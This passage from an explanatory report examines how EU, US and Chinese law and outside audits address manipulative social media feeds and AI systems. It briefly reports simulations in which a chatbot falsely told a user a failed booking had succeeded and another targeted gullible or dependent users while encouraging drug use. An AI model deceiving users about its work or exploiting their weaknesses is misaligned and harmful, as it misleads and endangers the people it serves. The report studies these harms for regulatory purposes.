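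In Europe, companies have less freedom to leave manipulation out of their risk assessments. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that makers of the most capable models must always assess: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, especially through long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

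Companies that sign the Code must set measurable levels for each of the four risks, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on every such company, and the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. OpenAI can therefore leave persuasion out of its framework but must still assess manipulation for its European regulator.

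The Code applies to general-purpose models, so it does not reach an ordinary feed-ranking system, however many people use it.

### Applying the AI Act's ban to a feed

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to any AI system, including a social media feed. It has banned certain manipulative practices since February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To apply the first of these bans, a regulator must show that a system used a manipulative technique, that the technique distorted behaviour, and that the distortion led to significant harm.

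The ban applies only if the technique is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A feed that shows ordinary posts in a profitable order is not subliminal, since users can see every post. "Purposefully" seems to require an intention, which a ranking system trained on clicks may not have. But the ban covers systems with the objective *or the effect* of distorting behaviour, and the Commission accepts in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques that nobody planned. A regulator could look for this by comparing the system with a copy trained on simulated users whose preferences cannot change. If only the original gives up immediate clicks to change its users' preferences, it is pursuing that change as a strategy.

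The distortion must be material, meaning that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This standard is hard to meet. The experiment on X gives good evidence that the feed changed some opinions, but a change of opinion is not in itself a decision, and people who change their minds after seeing different posts have not necessarily lost the ability to judge those posts.

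The Act requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. The harm can be to the user, another person or a group, and the Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time. Years of lost sleep might therefore count, though losing ten minutes once would not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, but a regulator would have trouble proving this under a rule that depends on people making decisions they would not otherwise have made.

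An ordinary engagement-trained feed would therefore probably escape the ban. The regulator would have a much stronger case against a chatbot that tells a user a failed booking has gone through, as one did in simulations by Williams and colleagues. It deceives the user, who then travels without a reservation, so only the size of the harm is in doubt.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Learning software can exploit others. In the same simulations, the chatbot that encouraged drug use picked out users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and gullibility is not one of the Act's categories. Lawmakers listed the weaknesses they already knew, so the Act would prohibit exploiting a newly discovered one only if the first ban covered it.

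### Europe's rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the more practical tool for regulating social media feeds, because a regulator can enforce much of it without proving that anybody was manipulated. It has applied since 2023 to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free and informed decisions. It does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law, so it excludes many familiar tricks. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations, and Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks every year, including risks to elections,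 children and users' mental wellbeing, and to consider their recommender systems when they do so. Outside auditors check compliance annually, and fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Part of the fine was for deceptive design, because X sold blue checkmarks that had previously meant a verified identity. The rest was for a defective archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers who wanted public data, and none was for the way X ranks posts.

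In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations made TikTok addictive, and that the company had not properly assessed the harm. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen breaks and changing the recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings and had the chance to reply before any decision. The case depends on whether TikTok assessed and reduced a foreseeable risk, so the Commission does not need to show that the software intended anything.

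Private groups can also use the Act. In October 2025, after a Dutch digital rights group sued, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to offer Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easily found feed without profiling and to remember their choice. The apps had been returning people to the profiled feed. A chronological feed would not remove all of the algorithm's influence, because people already follow many accounts that it suggested.

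The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with deceptive and addictive design, unfair personalisation and similar practices across consumer services, including those that are not platforms. It consulted the public from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Even if the proposal arrived on time, the rules would not apply until Parliament and the member states had agreed on a text and companies had been given time to adapt.

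### Juries and state laws in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of either European act, so much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so thousands of plaintiffs, including families, school districts and states, have sued over how companies designed their products instead.

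The first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a young woman who had used social media since childhood. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child safety on its platforms.

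These verdicts matter because thousands of similar claims are pending, but they provide limited evidence about manipulation. The Los Angeles jury decided that negligent design was a substantial factor in one person's harm. It did not have to decide which feature caused which harm, or whether any algorithm had learned to exploit her. A verdict does not bind other courts, and appeal judges can overturn it.

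Some states regulate how feeds select posts. California passed a law in 2024 against giving children an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, and New York passed a similar one. California's definition covers feeds that select users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device, whether or not the feed is addictive in the medical sense. There are exceptions, such as for searches and accounts the viewer has chosen to follow. A regulator can check this from the software alone, but the rule treats a feed of piano lessons chosen from a child's viewing history the same as a feed of dangerous dares.

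China has gone furthest in writing the goal into law. Rules in force since March 2022 forbid recommendation algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require companies to let people switch off personalised recommendations. The short-video platform in the study by Luo and colleagues ran its bedtime campaign that spring, and late-night viewing rose. If nobody measures the outcome, a company can follow the spirit of a rule and still increase the behaviour it meant to reduce.

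### How an outside audit works

Both regulators and courts need evidence from inside systems that change every day. Auditors have four main ways of getting it.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the feed responds to one controlled difference between users | Any effect on people |
| Donated data | What real people saw and did | People who do not volunteer, and often what happens in phone apps |
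| Platform logs | Behaviour of all users, including in the company's own experiments | Beliefs, and anything the company did not record |
| Randomised feed changes | Whether a change in the feed causes a change in people | Slow effects and effects on society as a whole |

An auditor using test accounts might create 50 that linger on dieting videos and 50 that do not, then compare their feeds. The auditor needs many of each because even identical accounts receive different posts. This method can show that a platform sends dieting content to accounts that appear interested in it. It cannot show how the content affects a person's appetite or self-esteem, because programs operate the accounts. Platforms also try to detect and block automated accounts, so an auditor may see only what the platform shows to suspected bots.

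Donated data let researchers study real users. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their own records, which they can pass on to researchers, and browser extensions can record a feed as it appears. But volunteers tend to differ from other users. If heavy night-time users make up 5 per cent of a platform but only 1 per cent of donors, a sample of 1,000 donors contains 10 of them, which is too few to learn much about the people at greatest risk.

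Logs solve that problem, and Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request them to study systemic risks. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect in October 2025. But the auditor still depends on the company for complete records. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had supplied to academics left out about half of its American users, an error that affected several years of research.

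The most useful logs may be those of old A/B tests. A platform that has compared two ranking systems on millions of people has already run a randomised experiment on every outcome it recorded, including those it never examined. A regulator could ask, for example, how each system affected late-night use among teenagers, without exposing anyone to a new test. The Digital Services Act lets regulators demand an explanation of how a company's algorithms work and how it tests them. An auditor should request every test of a given feature, because a company that chooses which ones to hand over can create the same false impression as a journal that publishes only successes.

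If no old test answers the question, researchers can randomise the feed themselves, either with the platform's help or, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X, with a browser extension. This gives the best evidence of cause and effect, at least for volunteers over a few weeks. George and colleagues propose auditing behaviour logs instead, which would require no experiment, but nobody has shown that this works on a feed.

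An investigation would normally combine these methods. Suppose a regulator suspects that a feed keeps people awake. It could use test accounts to check whether the feed changes after midnight, logs to count how many people are still scrolling at 3 a.m., and a randomised change to test whether those people would sleep more with a different ranking. It would still need the company's internal messages to learn whether anyone intended this effect.

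### Consent and review for A/B tests

American rules on human research apply mainly to studies that the government funds or universities conduct. A company that tests two versions of its own product generally needs neither specific consent from users nor approval from an ethics board. The disputes over Facebook's emotion study and the Zurich experiment on Reddit make it reasonable to ask whether companies should need either.

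US senators introduced the DETOUR Act in 2019 and again in later years, but it did not pass. It would have required the largest platforms to get informed consent from users for behavioural or psychological experiments and to set up independent boards to approve those experiments.

Requiring consent for every test would achieve little. Companies run tens of thousands of tests, most of them about layout, speed or wording, and people who face constant requests click "accept" without reading. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which would make the results less reliable.

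It would also give companies an odd incentive to skip testing. A company would need users' permission to try a new ranking system on 1 per cent of them, but not to impose it on everybody untested. The untested launch would expose a hundred times as many people, and the company would learn less about the effect, yet people often judge the experiment more harshly. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) described hypothetical policies to several thousand participants, who tended to find it less appropriate to compare two policies in a randomised experiment than to impose either one on everyone.

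Review makes more sense if it depends on risk and covers launches as well as tests. A company could send reviewers any change that aims to alter users' emotions, beliefs or opinion of themselves, selects people by a likely weakness, involves children, deceives anyone, or withholds something users would expect to receive. Facebook's emotion study would have met the first condition, and a new button colour would meet none. If a company runs 20,000 tests a year and 1 per cent qualify, a small board could handle the resulting 200 cases, or about four a week.

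Such a list would still miss a test with an innocent purpose and a harmful effect. The bedtime clips were meant to help people, and the GPT-4o update looked like a routine improvement. Reviewers would therefore also need the power to decide which outcomes the company must monitor, such as sleep or complaints, and at what point it must stop the test. When a risky test only works if people don't know the details, the company could ask for general consent in advance and explain the test afterwards, as psychologists do. Reviewers on the company's payroll may hesitate to block a profitable change, so some reviewers should come from outside, and the company should publish how often reviewers reject a test.

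### The case against strict rules

Disagreement over what counts as manipulation gives critics of regulation a strong argument. People can reach different conclusions about the same feed depending on whether they judge it by incentive, intent, covertness or harm, and a company that faces a fine of 7 per cent of its turnover will avoid anything that might count as manipulation. Large firms can pay lawyers to work out what is allowed, but small ones may drop useful features instead. Rules about mechanisms, such as California's, are clearer but also cover harmless personalisation. Duties to assess and measure a risk avoid some of the difficulty, because companies can comply with them before there is an agreed definition of manipulation.

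Restricting experiments would also have a downside for users. Companies can find out whether a warning label or a screen break works only by testing it, because good intentions and expert predictions are not reliable guides. If a rule made testing slow and expensive, companies would be less likely to compare their current design with a better one. This is a good reason to exempt low-risk tests, but a weaker reason to exempt tests designed to find people's insecurities.

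Free expression sets a firmer limit on regulation, particularly in the United States. A government that can order a platform to demote "manipulative" posts could use that power against its opponents. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as constitutionally protected speech, at least where the platform applies its own content standards. The majority expressly did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behavior.

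An engagement-trained feed may fit that description. A company could answer that its ranking does express editorial judgement, but this defence could expose it to liability. About eight weeks after the Supreme Court's decision, a federal appeals court ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* that Section 230 does not protect recommendations that count as the platform's own speech. The court allowed a mother to sue over videos that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died after attempting a "blackout challenge".
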